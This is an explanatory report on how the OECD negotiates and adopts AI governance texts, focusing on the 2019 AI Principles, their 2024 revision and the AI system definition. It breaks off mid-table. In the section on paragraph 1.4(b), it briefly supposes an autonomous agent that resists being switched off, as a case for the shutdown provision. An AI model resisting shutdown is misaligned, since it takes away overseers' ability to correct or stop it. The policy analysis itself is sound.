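# How AI governance norms are adopted by intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD

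## How the OECD makes decisions and who can bring it a proposal

AI governance norms are shared expectations about how governments and companies should develop, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these norms are law, and others are texts that governments negotiate in intergovernmental bodies (organisations whose members are states). Such texts are often not legally binding, although the governments that sign them accept a political commitment. Lawyers call them soft law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produces a great deal of soft law, and since 2019 this has included principles, definitions and reporting forms for AI.

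Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty on 14 December 1960: eighteen European states (counting Turkey), Canada and the United States. Membership has roughly doubled since. Under the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), members pursue economic growth, employment and trade, and promise to keep one another informed, consult continually and carry out studies. The OECD makes no loans and runs no court. Its staff collect data, write reports and convene civil servants from national governments, and some of those meetings lead to texts that the members endorse.

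### From a staff paper to a Council text

Every formal act of the OECD comes from its Council. Each member has a seat, normally filled by its ambassador, and the European Commission takes part without a vote. Once a year, ministers replace the ambassadors for a two-day session called the Ministerial Council Meeting.

Ambassadors cannot be experts in every subject the OECD covers, so committees do the detailed work. The Digital Policy Committee, whose delegates come from member governments and partner countries, is responsible for AI. It descends from a committee that the Council set up in 1982, and it was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024, so older documents use that name. The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) reports to it. The OECD says AIGO's members are mostly the national officials in charge of AI policy in their own countries. They direct the committee's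 AI work, which covers reviews of national policies, impact assessment, measurement, foresight, and help for governments applying the OECD's AI Principles.

Two other groups matter but cannot adopt anything. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, writes the papers and prepares the meetings. The Network of Experts (ONE AI) consists of advisory groups of unpaid volunteers from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society.

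The staff usually start by writing a paper on the proposal, often with comments from an expert group. They and the group's co-chairs present it to the Working Party, where government delegates ask for changes, and then to the Digital Policy Committee. A report or toolkit need not go further, but the committee sends a draft legal instrument to the Council, which decides whether to adopt it. In an update on its standard-setting, the OECD (2024) called this a "bottom-up" approach under "top-down" political oversight.

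Informal groups can also grow into official ones. In 2018 the committee gathered an informal expert group to scope what became the AI Principles. It liked the result enough to create the Network of Experts in July 2019, and according to the OECD it has renewed the network's mandate every year since the first meeting in early 2020. The network's group on national AI policies advised governments informally until early 2022, when the committee turned it into the present Working Party, a body of government delegates with a formal mandate.

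The Recommendation on Quantum Technologies is a recent example of the whole process. OECD staff first published a primer for policymakers. By June 2025 the Digital Policy Committee and the committee for science and technology policy had started work on a Recommendation, though the OECD's next update on standard-setting still listed it among longer-term plans (OECD, 2025). Ministers welcomed the finished text at their meeting of 3 and 4 June 2026 (OECD, 2026). Other texts take longer. Ministers responsible for public governance called for work on user-centred public services in 2022. Their committee was still developing the Recommendation in May 2024, and the Council adopted it within the next thirteen months.

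### Why one member can stop a text

Article 6 of the OECD Convention requires "mutual agreement of all the Members" for both binding decisions and non-binding recommendations, so a single vote against can block either. Each member has one vote, whatever its size or share of the budget. The members may use a different rule in special cases only if they agree to it unanimously.

A government that dislikes a text but is willing to let the others adopt it can abstain. The text then applies to every member except the one that abstained. This makes consensus easier to reach than it sounds, because a reluctant member can opt out with little effect on the others. Abstention does not help when a member objects to the text existing at all, for example because it fears that the text will become the reference point for trade talks or other countries' laws.

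The possibility of a veto affects drafting long before anyone votes. A delegate who expects her ambassador to object in the Council has good reason to object in the Working Party, where her colleagues can still change the text to win her country's support. Members tend to reach unanimity by weakening the wording, for example by turning a duty into an encouragement or adding a qualifier. Article 3 of the Convention contains a qualifier of this kind, in which members promise to take co-ordinated action "where appropriate".

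A meeting that needs a record without a negotiated text can also produce a chair's statement. Finland, which chaired the June 2026 ministerial meeting, issued the main statement, the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026), under its sole responsibility. In 2023 and 2024, the ministers had issued statements of their own. A chair's statement can signal where a discussion went, but it commits no other government. If an advocate's favoured phrase appears in one, that does not mean governments agreed to it.

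### Decisions, Recommendations, Declarations and guidance

The OECD has five categories of legal instrument. Guidance does not belong to any of them, but the OECD counts it among its "standards", a broader term that covers legal instruments and other principles and guidelines.

| Form | Who adopts it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The Council | Binds every member that did not abstain | Control of cross-border movements of waste for recovery |
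| Recommendation | The Council | Not binding; a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents will do their best | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence |
| Declaration (in the category "Substantive Outcome Documents") | The governments that the text lists, usually at a ministerial or other high-level meeting | Not binding; general principles or long-term goals, in solemn form | Declaration on science, technology and innovation policies, 2024 |
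| International agreement | The states that join it | Binds those states | Anti-Bribery Convention |
| Arrangements, understandings and others | Varies | Varies | Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits |
| Guidance (not a legal instrument) | Usually a committee | None of its own | Due diligence guidance for responsible AI, 2026 |

An Adherent is a country, OECD member or not, that has signed up to a text. A Recommendation is an act of the Council and needs the agreement of every member that doesn't abstain. A Declaration is adopted by the governments named in it, so in principle a government that refuses can stay off the list, but Declarations are usually more general.

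Guidance is the easiest form to produce and revise, and it can gain authority later. For instance, the OECD Council has issued a Recommendation asking governments to promote the OECD's general guidance on due diligence for companies.

In June 2025 the OECD had 270 legal instruments in force, out of around 500 it had developed since its creation, and it described the vast majority as not legally binding. *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a study by the Brazilian think tank Instituto Talanoa, put the number at 258 in 2022, so the total has grown slowly. The Council adopted a record 30 new or updated instruments in the year before the June 2023 ministerial meeting, then 16 and 15 in the next two periods.

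Many of these were revisions. According to the OECD, updates made up 65 per cent between June 2023 and May 2024, including a revision of the AI Recommendation. It also repealed 77 instruments between May 2016 and May 2024, mostly because a newer text had replaced them. Proposing an amendment to an existing text is often more realistic than proposing a new one, because the members have already agreed that the OECD should address the subject. Committees must now review the relevance of all their instruments whenever they renew their own mandates, which provides a scheduled opportunity to request an amendment.

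### Ways to bring a proposal

National delegations are the strongest channel for a proposal. A delegate can ask for a topic to go on the agenda, propose wording, nominate experts, offer money and withhold consent. No other participant can do all of this. But a delegation cannot get a text adopted over another member's opposition, so a government that wants one adopted must find allies and learn early who will resist. For an outsider, the practical route often begins with the ministry in their own country that sends the official to the Working Party.

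The Secretariat has no vote, but it writes the first draft, which largely settles which options the delegates will argue about. Under Article 10 of the Convention, the Secretary-General may also submit proposals to the Council or any other OECD body. Article 11 forbids the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, but their independence is limited because they can work only on what the members fund and must keep the confidence of delegations that can veto the outcome.

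The programme of work and budget sets those tasks. Committees submit preliminary programmes setting out their intended work, and the Council approves the money. The Convention requires the Secretary-General to present a budget every year. According to the OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026), each committee must now attach a plan for collaboration with other committees, and members receive more consolidated guidance on priorities for the whole organisation. An idea that is not in the programme has no staff time assigned to it, so even a sympathetic official may be able to do little with it until the next round of planning.

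Members pay the general expenses according to a scale that the Council sets. Governments and others can also make voluntary contributions to particular projects, which gives them influence because the money pays for analysts and meetings that the regular budget would not cover. Members monitor these contributions, and in 2022 and 2023 the OECD tightened its checks on them and widened its vetting of grants from private donors and from economies outside the membership. It has since created a Priority Fund and a multi-donor mechanism for cross-cutting projects that the members agree on. A donor can thus speed up the study of a question but cannot buy the adoption of a text. If delegations suspect that a grant was conditional on a particular conclusion, the money could hurt the proposal.

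The OECD recognises four bodies that represent organised interests in its digital work: Business at OECD (BIAC), the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), which represents internet engineers. All four take part in the Working Party and nominate experts. They can comment on drafts, supply evidence and lobby delegates at meetings, but they have no vote in the Council.

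The four groups also differ in reach. BIAC and TUAC have had institutional status since 1962, and the OECD holds annual consultations between each of them and the Secretary-General and Council. CSISAC and ITAC work at the level of the digital committee. Business at OECD's *Competitive Through Connections* (2026) records that BIAC held its 2025 consultation with the OECD's leadership and the ambassadors in February of that year. BIAC also meets with ministers, works in committees and working parties, and advises the G7 and G20 through the business forums attached to them. When the quantum text appeared, Business at OECD's *OECD landmark recommendation on quantum technologies* welcomed it as the first international standard on the subject. A civil society group with a proposal on AI safety would need another way to reach several of these levels, most plausibly through a friendly government.

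Requests from outside the OECD can move a subject up its agenda quickly. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, both commission work from the OECD. The G7, for example, asked for a reporting framework for companies that develop advanced AI. Such requests bring political backing and usually a deadline. The OECD can also build on the work later. Its Tourism Committee planned a new legal instrument partly on the basis of a report that it had written for the G20. However, neither group can adopt an OECD instrument, and most OECD members do not belong to the G7 and may see no reason to accept a text that seven governments requested.

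The main advantage of public consultation is that anyone can take part. OECD directorates consult online and in person when they develop or review their work, and expert groups may invite comments on their drafts. A good submission can correct an error or supply a case the drafters missed, but it does not give its author a seat in the later negotiation. Submitting on time matters because, under the OECD expert groups' rules, participants should not reopen a question after the comment period closes unless the group agrees that new information justifies it.

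### Seats in the Network of Experts

An expert seat is the easiest formal position for a researcher or engineer to get. Under the network's 2024 terms of reference, delegates of governments and of the four stakeholder groups nominate candidates by writing to the Secretariat and describing their qualifications. The Secretariat passes the names to the co-chairs of the relevant expert group, who decide whether to invite them.

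Each member country may nominate up to two experts per group as members. The co-chairs and the Secretariat may invite a partner country, a non-OECD country that takes part in the work, to do the same. Stakeholder groups may also appoint two members, and any further nominees count as observers. Countries can sometimes add observers as well. Observers take part in the discussions as members do, and the only difference in practice is that members may get priority when a meeting room is too small.

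The co-chairs or the Secretariat can also invite people directly when a group lacks some specialised knowledge or its membership is unbalanced, though the Secretariat needs the co-chairs' approval to do so. This may be the better route for specialists in a narrow field, such as the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, because they need not wait for a government to think of them. It also gives a few people considerable influence over who joins the group. The Secretariat selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries and relevant experts, and the co-chairs help it set the group's direction.

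The work is unpaid, and the OECD does not normally cover travel. Groups meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks and exchange documents in between. The OECD estimates that this takes a minimum of roughly two and a half hours a month for participants and three to five for co-chairs. Seats last one year, and the co-chairs review attendance and contributions before renewing them. An expert who changes jobs must tell the Secretariat and the nominating body, which may choose a replacement. Companies and ministries can easily spare the time and pay for travel, but a small charity or an independent academic may find this harder, especially if the useful conversations happen around the meetings in Paris.

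Experts do not represent the OECD and cannot issue official guidance on its behalf. They must use their own judgement even when it conflicts with the interests of whoever nominated them, and they may not share the group's papers without permission. A campaigner who joins the group therefore gives up some freedom to use what she learns there in her campaigning.

The groups also decide differently from the Council. Their co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody objects to a deliverable or recommendation at the last meetings or through official channels. They may accept rough consensus, in which a minority disagrees but a broad majority agrees. The rules require that majority to be at least 50 per cent plus one. In a group of forty, 21 supporters would meet this minimum, but few people would call that a broad majority, so the co-chairs have to judge whether support is broad enough.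 If the group cannot reach rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided that it describes the disagreement neutrally.

A single expert cannot block a paper the way a single government can block a Recommendation, and one delegation can stop a proposal that the experts backed unanimously. Experts can still put an idea into a paper that delegates will have to read, along with evidence and workable wording. This matters most when governments suddenly need such a paper.

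### Timing: Kingdon's policy window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington, the American political scientist John Kingdon examined how subjects rise and fall on the agenda. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of problems that officials notice through indicators, crises and complaints. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists develop and criticise among themselves, often for years. The political stream includes elections, changes of staff and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes decision-makers willing to act. A proposal then has a chance if somebody, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, connects it to that moment. Windows close quickly, so a proposal that nobody has worked out beforehand usually misses them.

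Some policy windows open on a schedule, such as when a programme comes up for renewal. The OECD's scheduled windows include the annual ministerial meeting, the planning of the programme of work, and the review of instruments when a committee's mandate is renewed. Other windows open after an accident or a technical surprise. The theory describes US politics, so applying it to the OECD requires some care. An American advocate can win with a majority in Congress and the president's signature, while an OECD text needs a window that is open, or at least not firmly shut, in every member country at the same time.

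### Why governments act on texts that do not bind them

The OECD reports a high level of implementation of its standards, which it attributes to the evidence behind them, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. Instituto Talanoa instead emphasizes peer pressure, exerted through transparency and comparisons of countries' performance, because OECD instruments carry no sanctions, even when they are legally binding. It adds that effectiveness varies greatly among members.

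The two accounts are compatible, since periodic reviews are one place where comparison happens. The evidence for high implementation is weaker than the official account suggests. Committees completed nine implementation reports in the year to May 2024. All nine found significant efforts by Adherents and gave examples of domestic changes, but the OECD based these findings on information from the members themselves.

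A government that wants to join the OECD goes through a technical evaluation against all the organisation's legal instruments and receives recommendations on where to bring its policies into line. An OECD Recommendation, though not legally binding, can therefore become in effect a condition of membership for candidate countries, while existing members face no comparable test.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) offers a more general explanation, drawing on the histories of women's suffrage and the laws of war. It divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed individuals called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to accept the norm, often from a base in an international organisation. If enough states accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins.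 More governments then adopt the norm, even without much pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, the esteem of their peers and the comfort of conforming. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit and hardly debate it.

Many norms never reach the tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and that some states matter more because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For norms about the most advanced AI, the states that host the leading developers are the obvious candidates. China, unlike the United States, is not a member of the OECD, which limits how far a norm cascade within it could go on its own.

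*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) examines why states choose weak legal forms. Soft law is quicker to negotiate, restricts governments less, and lets them revise their commitments as they learn more about a subject they do not yet understand, such as AI. The same features also let a government sign a commitment and then do little to carry it out.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that high compliance with international agreements may prove very little, because states often agree only to what they would have done anyway. The paper is about treaties, but its argument applies at least as strongly to the OECD, where any member can veto a text. Consensus removes many of the provisions that some government would have found hard to carry out, so what remains is easier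 to implement. A fair test of an OECD text on AI would therefore compare what governments and companies did after its adoption with what they were already doing or planning.

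## The 2019 AI Principles and their 2024 revision

The OECD has built most of its later AI work on its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation contains ten short statements, known as the OECD AI Principles. Five describe how people should develop and use AI: for inclusive growth and well-being, with respect for human rights and fairness, transparently, safely, and with somebody accountable for the result. The other five advise governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019 and revised it substantially in May 2024.

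### From a G7 meeting to a Council text

OECD sources give two starting points for the organisation's work on the AI Principles. *AI at the OECD* (2019), by the OECD director Andrew Wyckoff, starts with a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Japan in April 2016. The official background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts with an OECD Technology Foresight Forum on AI, also in 2016.

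At the G7 meeting in Takamatsu, Japan proposed that governments discuss shared, non-binding principles for AI research and development. In 2017 it published draft guidelines for other countries to discuss. The draft covered transparency, safety, security and accountability, which all appear in the headings of the OECD's 2019 Recommendation. It also included a principle of "controllability", meaning that developers should consider whether people can keep control of a system. The Recommendation has no heading on controllability, and its closest equivalent is a brief reference to "capacity for human determination".

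Later G7 meetings supplied some of the language. In March 2018 the group's innovation ministers met in Montreal and issued a statement on AI that, according to the White House, connected economic growth with "increasing trust in and adoption of AI". Two months later the OECD's digital committee agreed to form an expert group to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The near-identical phrase suggests that the committee started from wording seven of its members had already accepted, which helps avoid early disagreement.

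The staff had already held a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in October 2017, and had studied the technology, its economic and social effects, and what governments were doing about it. In its May 2018 decision, the committee anticipated a draft Recommendation in 2019, so it had a legal form in mind before the experts first met.

The expert group held four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then drafted a Recommendation based on the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it on 22 May, at its annual ministerial meeting. Forty-two countries signed up that day: the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019).

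In June 2019, the G20 summit in Osaka, held under Japan's presidency, produced a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. OECD documents differ on how firmly the leaders committed themselves, with one saying they "welcomed" the principles and another that they "endorsed" them. The G20 version still mattered because it brought the text to governments outside the OECD. Six G20 countries (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) had not become Adherents to the Recommendation itself by December 2023. The OECD's later review of how countries had carried out the Recommendation assessed only Adherents, so it did not cover governments that had accepted only the G20 version.

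### Who sat in the 2018–19 expert group

The OECD published a list of the group's members with the delegation each belonged to. A count of that list gives 55 people:

| Delegation | Members |
|---|---|
| National governments (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 |
| Internet technical community (ITAC) | 1 |
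| Invited experts | 13 |

Governments and the Commission held 60 per cent of the seats in what the OECD describes as a multi-stakeholder group. South Korea and the United States had three seats each, more than any other country. The chair, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that would receive the group's work. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part, although they were not OECD members. Sixteen of the 36 OECD members, including Italy and Spain, had no delegate and had to rely on the committee stage to give their views.

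Some governments filled seats with people who were not officials. Japan sent two professors, New Zealand sent a university lecturer, and Slovenia sent an AI researcher, Marko Grobelnik, who helped lead the subgroup on what counts as AI.

The thirteen invitations changed the balance between the other interests. Five went to people from companies or industrial laboratories: Verity Harding of DeepMind, Jack Clark of OpenAI, and staff of Element AI, Telekom Innovation Laboratories and Cosmo Tech. Five went to researchers at Harvard, MIT and the French computer science institute INRIA, two to civil society organisations and one to a UNESCO official. Together, the invited experts and official delegations gave industry about nine seats, civil society four and the unions two. The industry figure is approximate because OpenAI had begun as a non-profit and the head of Cosmo Tech also represented a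 research institute.

Seats are a rough measure of influence, because the group did some of its work in two subgroups, whose leaders probably had more effect on the text than ordinary members did. One subgroup worked on defining AI and the other on the stages of an AI system's life. Jim Kurose, an official of the US National Science Foundation, and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA led the subgroup on life stages. The subgroups also drew on eight people from outside the group, including the chair of the international standards committee on AI.

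### What the government delegates kept

The committee kept the experts' outline almost unchanged. Wyckoff described the group's result as five principles for trustworthy AI, four recommendations for national policy and one for international co-operation, and ministers adopted that structure. The group's scoping paper, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, also set out a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for the stages of its life. The Recommendation defines both the AI system and its lifecycle.

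The delegates' most visible contribution was to turn this outline into an act of the Council. In the Recommendation, the Council tells governments to promote the principles, calls on companies and other "AI actors" to follow them, invites countries outside the OECD to join, and gives the committee follow-up tasks.

The adopted wording also contains many qualifiers, as consensus texts tend to. Four of the five principles for AI actors ask for conduct that fits the context and is "consistent with the state of art". Under the 2019 principle on transparency, for example, a company should provide meaningful information, but what is meaningful depends on the setting and on what is technically possible. These qualifiers could just as easily have come from the expert group as from delegates in the committee, since government nominees already made up most of the group. The matching outlines show that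 delegates kept the same subjects, but not how much they changed the sentences under each heading.

The committee approved a legal text only about a month after the group's last meeting, probably because many delegations' own nominees had helped write the draft. Objections that would otherwise have come up in March could come up the previous autumn.

### Why the United States agreed

In 2019 the first Trump administration was wary of international commitments on technology. In May, the month the OECD adopted the AI Principles, it declined to support the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to act against violent extremism online. Its support for the Principles therefore needs some explanation.

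Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, gave the administration's reasons for supporting the Recommendation in a speech in Paris on the eve of its adoption. The speech is reproduced in LittleSis' *Referenced in g7 oecd talk Executive Order 13859*, an entry in an online database about powerful people. Kratsios praised the Recommendation for favouring "light touch" policy, research and open data. He said that many of its subjects matched those of the American AI Initiative, which President Trump had created by executive order in February 2019. He argued that hasty regulation would give authoritarian governments an advantage, and presented the Recommendation as the first set of AI principles shared by the United States and "like-minded democracies".

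The choice of forum also mattered. Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, wrote that the OECD was unusual because its members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation. Fiona Alexander, who was a senior official at the US Department of Commerce and had sat in the expert group, described the OECD as a place where the United States could keep promoting "a pro-innovation agenda". A text negotiated there did not need China's consent, and American officials had taken part from the beginning.

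Both are public statements by officials presenting a success, so they probably leave out any reluctance or bargaining. In The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, AI policy researcher Jessica Cussins Newman noted that the administration had said little about the ethics of AI until the February order, so the Principles arrived soon after a change in American policy. Fortune (2019) credited Kratsios personally but described the principles as "mostly fluffy stuff". If that description is fair, it also helps explain the agreement, because a general, non-binding text required little that Washington did not already intend to do.

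US support also had limits that matter for AI safety. Kratsios warned against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition". In 2019 that would have covered most of the severe harms people feared from advanced AI. The United States might well have resisted a draft that named the loss of human control over AI as a risk. The Recommendation instead stated that systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk", which left governments free to decide later what the risks were.

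### How the five-year report led to the 2024 revision

When the Council adopted the Recommendation, it told the digital committee to monitor how countries carried it out, consult other committees, and report back "no later than five years following its adoption", which meant by May 2024. The clause did not require a revision, but it obliged governments to discuss whether the text was still relevant and the OECD to record the answer.

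The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023, before the deadline and separately from the other revisions. In December the staff sent delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance a questionnaire about difficulties in applying the Principles and the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The Working Party prepared the report and proposed amendments based on it. According to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee approved the revised text on 4 April 2024. The version of the report that went to ministers is dated 24 April, and the Council adopted the revision on 3 May. The report and the amendments thus moved through the OECD together, and the report served partly to justify changes that delegates had already agreed on.

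In that report the OECD (2024) judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but proposed changes to each principle. Most of the changes responded to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. But the report proposed new language on safety "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", and cited the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom had held in November 2023.

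Under the new paragraph 1.4(b), mechanisms should allow people to ensure that AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" are "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This was the first time the Principles expressly covered stopping or retiring a system because of how it behaved. The committee approved the wording only about five months after the British summit. An advocate could hardly have obtained a new Recommendation in that time, but the scheduled review had already opened a text for amendment when the subject reached ministers.

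The paragraph also has weaknesses that a company's lawyers would notice. It applies "as appropriate", a qualifier missing from the report's description of the proposal. It does not specify who must provide the mechanisms, whereas the accountability principle assigns its duties to AI actors. It does not define "undesired behaviour" or mention loss of control, although the report gives loss of control as the reason for the change. The OECD's background note explains that systems should be overridden or shut down "by human interaction", but these words are not in the principle. The vague wording also has an advantage, since a government could apply the paragraph to a faulty hiring tool or to an autonomous agent that resists being switched off.

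Other changes reached further into the text:

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Systems should work safely under foreseeable misuse | Adds safeguards for intentional and unintentional misuse and for uses nobody intended |
| False information | No specific provision | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting free expression |
| Explanations | People affected should be able to understand the outcome | Information on data, factors or logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful" |
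| Risk management | Part of the safety principle | Part of accountability, with added responsible business conduct and co-operation with suppliers and users |
| Rules in different countries | No specific provision on compatibility | Governments should work towards compatible rules |
| Next report | Within five years of adoption | Within five years of revision, then at least every ten years |

The revision did not strengthen every provision. The 2024 provision on explanations lists more kinds of information that a company might disclose, but the phrase "where feasible and useful" gives the company a new reason to disclose less. Advocates who ask for a text to be reopened can expect others to propose amendments too.

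The new reporting clause requires the next review by May 2029. After that, the committee could wait up to ten years between reviews, which looks long for AI. It may report sooner, and governments can amend the text between reports, as they did when they changed the definition separately in 2023. But governments would need a reason to make such amendments, whereas the committee must meet its deadline even when nobody is pressing for a review.

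The European Union also became an Adherent with the revision, and its member governments raised no objection. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counted 47 adhering jurisdictions, including the EU.

### Whether the Principles changed national policy

When it launched the Principles, the OECD predicted that they would be influential despite having no legal force. It cited its privacy guidelines, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Five years later, in a report to ministers, it presented evidence that the AI Principles had been influential too. Only a few countries had national AI strategies in 2017, while 41 of the 46 Adherents had one by January 2024. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them.

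These numbers show a great deal of activity but are little evidence of what caused it. National officials report their policies to the database, and the OECD sorts them under the principles they fit, whether or not the Principles influenced them. The report's examples for the transparency principle include a 2016 French law on algorithms used by government, which France passed three years before the Principles existed. The report found "progress" on all ten principles, but this is an easy standard to meet because almost any sensible AI policy counts towards at least one of them.

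Direct borrowing is better evidence of the OECD's influence. According to the OECD, South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles in their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland included them in guidance for the public sector. Britain's 2023 white paper on AI regulation based its cross-sector principles on the OECD's, and Israel's draft policy also drew on them. The US standards agency NIST used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its guide to managing AI risks. The EU and the Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system in binding texts. The OECD's influence on these documents is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether the British or Israeli government would have written something much different without it.

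In their answers, most Adherents reported benefits from the Principles, such as guidance for new policies and closer alignment with other countries. Their main complaint was that the Principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures. Some gave no example of publicising them at home. Several said the Principles would not be enough to deal with the risks of AI without regulation, and one wanted more work on how well they address the risks of the most advanced systems.

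Some of the report's conclusions are also based on very few survey responses. The report states that most Adherents saw cyberattacks and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI, but its chart is based on seven replies. Seventeen Adherents answered the matching question about opportunities. The replies are a useful list of concerns, but they cannot show what 46 governments thought.

Independent research has found both similarities and differences among national AI strategies. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) recorded the goals, methods and principles in 74 national strategies published in English. Of these, 71 supported AI research and 68 included ethical use of AI, but only 23 included human rights as a goal. Fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation, and a similarly small number concentrated on laws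 and regulation. Principles on human dignity, or on diversity and inclusion, appeared in fewer than 35.

This pattern gives some reason to doubt that the OECD strongly influenced national AI strategies. Respect for human rights is central to the second OECD principle, yet many strategies leave it out. Nearly all of them include research funding and a general commitment to ethics, which governments might have chosen without the OECD. However, the study does not test OECD influence directly, because its sample includes countries such as Zambia and Bangladesh that never adhered to the Recommendation, and because a government may address human rights in a law instead of its AI strategy.

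Faveri and Bhasin also warn that governments facing the same technology at the same time may independently adopt similar policies. Canada, China and Finland published strategies in 2017, before the OECD's expert group existed, so the OECD could learn from them. National policies may therefore have influenced the Principles as well as been influenced by them.

A convincing study would compare Adherents with similar countries that did not sign, before and after 2019, and look for provisions distinctive to the OECD's text. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the modest conclusion that the Principles gave officials a shared vocabulary and a respectable source to cite, and shaped the wording of policy in several countries. There is much less evidence that they led governments to regulate when they otherwise would not have, or led companies to build safer systems.

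### The dispute over corporate influence

Some researchers think the Principles were general and undemanding because technology companies wanted them to be. Bradley McNeil makes this argument about several international bodies, including the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, in *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*. He studies digital constitutionalism, the effort to apply the language of rights and limits on power to the digital world. In his view, large companies adopt this language to influence how it is used. They can endorse human rights and transparency in general terms while resisting binding law, and then offer their own technical tools as the way to comply.

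McNeil identifies several routes for this influence: seats in expert groups and drafting committees, replies to consultations, the reports of Business at OECD, and articles on the OECD's own AI blog. A 2024 Business at OECD report on carrying out the AI Principles, for example, features Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and IBM. He cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs", and Li (2025), who argues that Google uses international bodies to spread norms that suit the industry. He also cites Veale and colleagues (2023), among others, for the criticism that such norms leave the companies' market power and control over technology untouched.

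Business and civil society groups both said they helped shape the Principles. USCIB (2019), the American affiliate of Business at OECD, announced that a core group of its members had "contributed directly" to the Principles, and added that they were, "importantly", not prescriptive. CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) credited civil society groups with "a key role" in the same text. These statements establish that both sides had access, but they don't show who changed what, because organisations have an interest in telling their members that their work paid off.

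The usual reply to the critics is that governments decide. In this case, governments and the European Commission held 33 of the 55 seats in the expert group, the committee of government delegates wrote the legal text, and any OECD member could have blocked it in the Council. The Principles also include provisions that companies had little obvious reason to request, such as respect for labour rights and a chance for people harmed by an AI system to challenge its output. The American government had its own reasons to prefer light regulation, which could explain the mild text without any hidden corporate influence.

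That reply is correct about formal power but does not fully answer the criticism. Companies can influence governments at home, long before delegates meet in Paris, and officials who know less about the technology may depend on them to explain what is feasible. If industry persuaded the US government that light regulation was best, a text that reflected the government's wishes would also reflect industry's. Influence can also show in what a document leaves out. The Recommendation encourages competition in general terms but makes no specific recommendations about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few firms.

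McNeil makes a stronger case that companies had access than that they changed the outcome. The case shows where companies could speak and how closely the resulting language suits them, but governments and companies could also have wanted the same thing. The best evidence would come from provisions on which they disagreed. A researcher could compare successive drafts with the written comments of delegations and stakeholder groups to see whose objections led to a sentence being removed or softened.

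## Shared definitions of "AI system" and "AI incident"

The definition of an AI system is the part of the OECD Recommendation that has gone furthest into binding law. A government that endorses a principle on transparency can decide how much to do about it, but regulators and courts have to apply a definition in a statute, which determines which products the statute covers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have borrowed the OECD's definition. Since 2022, OECD experts have also worked on a common definition of "AI incident" so that governments can record and compare the harm that AI causes.

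### What the 2023 revision changed

The 2019 definition had two sentences. The Council replaced it in November 2023, changing almost every part:

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Use of input | No wording | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content" |
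| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

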